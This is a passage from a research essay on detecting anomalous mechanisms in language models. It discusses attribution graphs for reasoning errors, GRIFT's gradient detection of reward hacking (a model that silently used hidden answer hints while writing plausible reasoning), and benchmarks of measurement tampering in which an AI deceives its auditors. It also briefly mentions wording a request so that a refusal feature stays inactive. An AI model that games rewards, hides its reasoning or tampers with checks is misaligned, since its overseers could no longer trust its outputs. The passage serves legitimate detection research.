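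A step's position might also have helped. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first mistake in each solution, so a wrong step was always the last one they kept. A graph can also grow as more text comes before it. This is worth checking because *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) found that, in reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, no single probe on activations located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

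CRV's task is also easier than a mechanistic anomaly detector's, because CRV learns from labelled mistakes. It depends heavily on having labels from the task it is tested on. On word problems, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.570, and one trained on Boolean logic had 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. The energy score, which needs no labelled mistakes, had 0.626. Training on all three tasks together restored CRV's AUROC to 0.706, but a defender has no labelled examples of an abnormal mechanism that nobody has seen.

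Detection from trusted examples alone might also fail because mistakes may not be outliers. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the lists in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. In this plot, a detector that measured distance from the mean of the correct steps would rate many of the mistakes as very normal, though other dimensions might separate them.

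The graphs did help explain one mistake. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model added 7 before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases are evidence that the graphs can locate components that cause mistakes, but they can't show how often this works.

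*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports a similar difference in systems that look up documents before answering. The study compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers in each dataset, and found that those for correct answers were deeper and spread credit more evenly over the evidence. As with CRV, the labels separated right answers from wrong ones, so neither study tested whether the graphs differ when a model reaches the same answer for different reasons.

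### Active features and active mechanisms

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* objects that current tools find active features, not active mechanisms. Attribution graphs partly meet this objection. Suppose two prompts activate the same two features, p and q, equally strongly, but attention carries p to the answer in the first prompt and q in the second. A list of active features is the same for both prompts, but an attribution graph can distinguish them because its arrow to the answer starts at p in the first and at q in the second.

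But an attribution graph leaves out features that should have been active and were not. Suppose a model normally refuses dangerous requests because a refusal feature blocks the answer. If a request is worded so that this feature stays inactive, the model answers as it would answer a harmless question. The feature is inactive for harmless questions too, so its absence from the graph looks normal. To detect the anomaly, a detector would need information that this particular request should have activated the feature. CRV's graphs also describe a model whose MLPs have been replaced with transcoders, and that model only approximates the original.

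Sensitivity to the weights addresses the objection more directly, because it measures which parameters an answer depends on. But if two mechanisms share most of their weights, their losses may rise and fall together even though the mechanisms do different things.

### Correct answers that used a loophole

The closest published test to a natural difference in reasons uses reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a loophole. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hid the correct answers to mathematics problems in the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. They did not train the model on examples of using these hints. It learned to use them because correct answers earned a reward, and it often wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned them.

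Wang and colleagues labelled the responses by replacing each correct hint with a wrong one. If the model still gave the correct answer, they counted the problem as solved. If the answer became wrong, they concluded that the model had relied on the hint. This label is much better than the presence of a trigger, because every prompt contains a hint and both groups of responses give the correct answer.

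Their method, GRIFT, adds small sets of trainable weights to five layers and calculates the gradient g̃ of the loss on the model's written response with respect to those weights. It compresses the gradient with a fixed random matrix M and scales the result to a length of 1:

F = Mg̃ / ‖Mg̃‖.

Responses whose gradients point in similar directions end up close together, regardless of the gradients' sizes. GRIFT divides the responses into two clusters. An expert (a strong language model in the experiments) inspects 16 responses from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the reward hacking. A response's score depends on its distances from the two cluster centres.

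On programming problems with similar hints, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer, scored about 60%. On mathematics, GRIFT worked from the earliest stages of training that Wang and colleagues tested. At those stages, the language model that read the reasoning reached at most 43%, and TRACE at most 53%.

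This is good evidence that gradients can separate two reasons for a correct answer. It doesn't show that they do so better than activations, because neither of the main baselines used activations. GRIFT also needs the whole batch of responses and some inspected examples. When more than 90% of the responses were hacks, its score fell because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size.

The reward-hacking group also probably contains harder problems, because a model is more likely to need the hint on problems it can't solve. Some of the separation in the gradients might therefore reflect difficulty, or differences in how the model writes about hard problems. Comparing problems of equal difficulty would help rule this out.

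### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had turned Christiano's diamond problem into an experiment three years earlier. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they built four datasets at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the first, each input is a short Python program in which a vault holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber take actions. Three measurements in the program check the maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed description of the vault's contents.

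In a real positive, all three measurements indicate a diamond and the diamond is there. In a fake positive, all three indicate a diamond but it is gone. For example, the protector rewrites two of the measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. The robber then swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard, so the third measurement, which tests hardness, indicates a diamond too. The detector has to separate real from fake positives, and it can't do so from the measurements alone because they are the same in both cases.

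The other datasets apply the same idea to different material:

- Stories describe an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors.
- Texts undergo a series of alterations, and the detector has to infer whether one particular condition caused them.
- Computer functions pass all their tests but may still be wrong.

The trusted examples are simple enough to rule out tampering. The untrusted examples include complicated honest cases as well as tampering, so a detector that flags everything unfamiliar will fail. Roger and colleagues also made some honest cases look suspicious. In the stories, an AI may really earn its profit through hacking or forgery, so a detector can't identify tampering from those words alone.

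Their detectors start with a language model fine-tuned to predict the measurements. Three of them apply a linear probe to its activations. The one that did best on the stories was trained on cases in which the measurements disagreed. If the hardness measurement indicates a diamond and the shine measurement does not, somebody may have tried to tamper and partly failed. A probe trained to recognise these cases can then check for the same signs when all the measurements agree.

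This probe was still far from perfect on the stories, and it clearly beat the simple baselines on the altered texts. Four methods beat those baselines on the vault programs, but no method did much better than the simplest ones on the computer functions. Roger and colleagues note that the altered texts and the computer functions contain no strong evidence from failed tampering. The probe depends on such evidence, so it would also have trouble with a careful tamperer, who might leave no failed attempts to learn from.

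None of the detectors in the study scored gradients or attributions. Jenner and colleagues called most of its methods pretty simple and thought better ones probably existed, but no one appears to have reported a gradient-based result on the benchmark since.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison needs matched inputs, the same output and no visible trigger. The question about two statements could provide all three. In the trusted set, the first statement would always be true and the second false. Half of the test prompts would keep this order, and the other half would reverse the same pairs. Both halves would use the same words and lead to the answer "yes", so a detector could tell them apart only with some information about which statements are true.

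A detector might still react to the false first statement without measuring why the model answered "yes". To check for this, the researcher could repeat the test with the question "Does this text contain two statements?" The answer is again "yes", but it no longer depends on whether either statement is true. A detector of abnormal reasons should flag the reversed pairs for the original question but not for the new one. A detector that flags them for both is probably responding to the content of the prompt.

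The researcher would also have to check that the model uses two mechanisms. Replacing the true statement with a false one should change the answer to "no", which would confirm that the answer depended on that statement. But the model might count the true statements, using the same mechanism in either order. In that case there would be no anomaly, and a detector that flagged no prompts would be correct.

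Another of Christiano's proposals avoids this uncertainty because the researcher writes part of the mechanism. A program turns 10,000 bits into a picture, and a network reports whether there is a square near the centre. The square may appear because the bits specified a square, or because four separately drawn lines happen to form one. If the two pictures are identical, everything inside the network is identical too, including its activations and Jacobians, so a detector could tell the two cases apart only by also examining the program that drew the picture.
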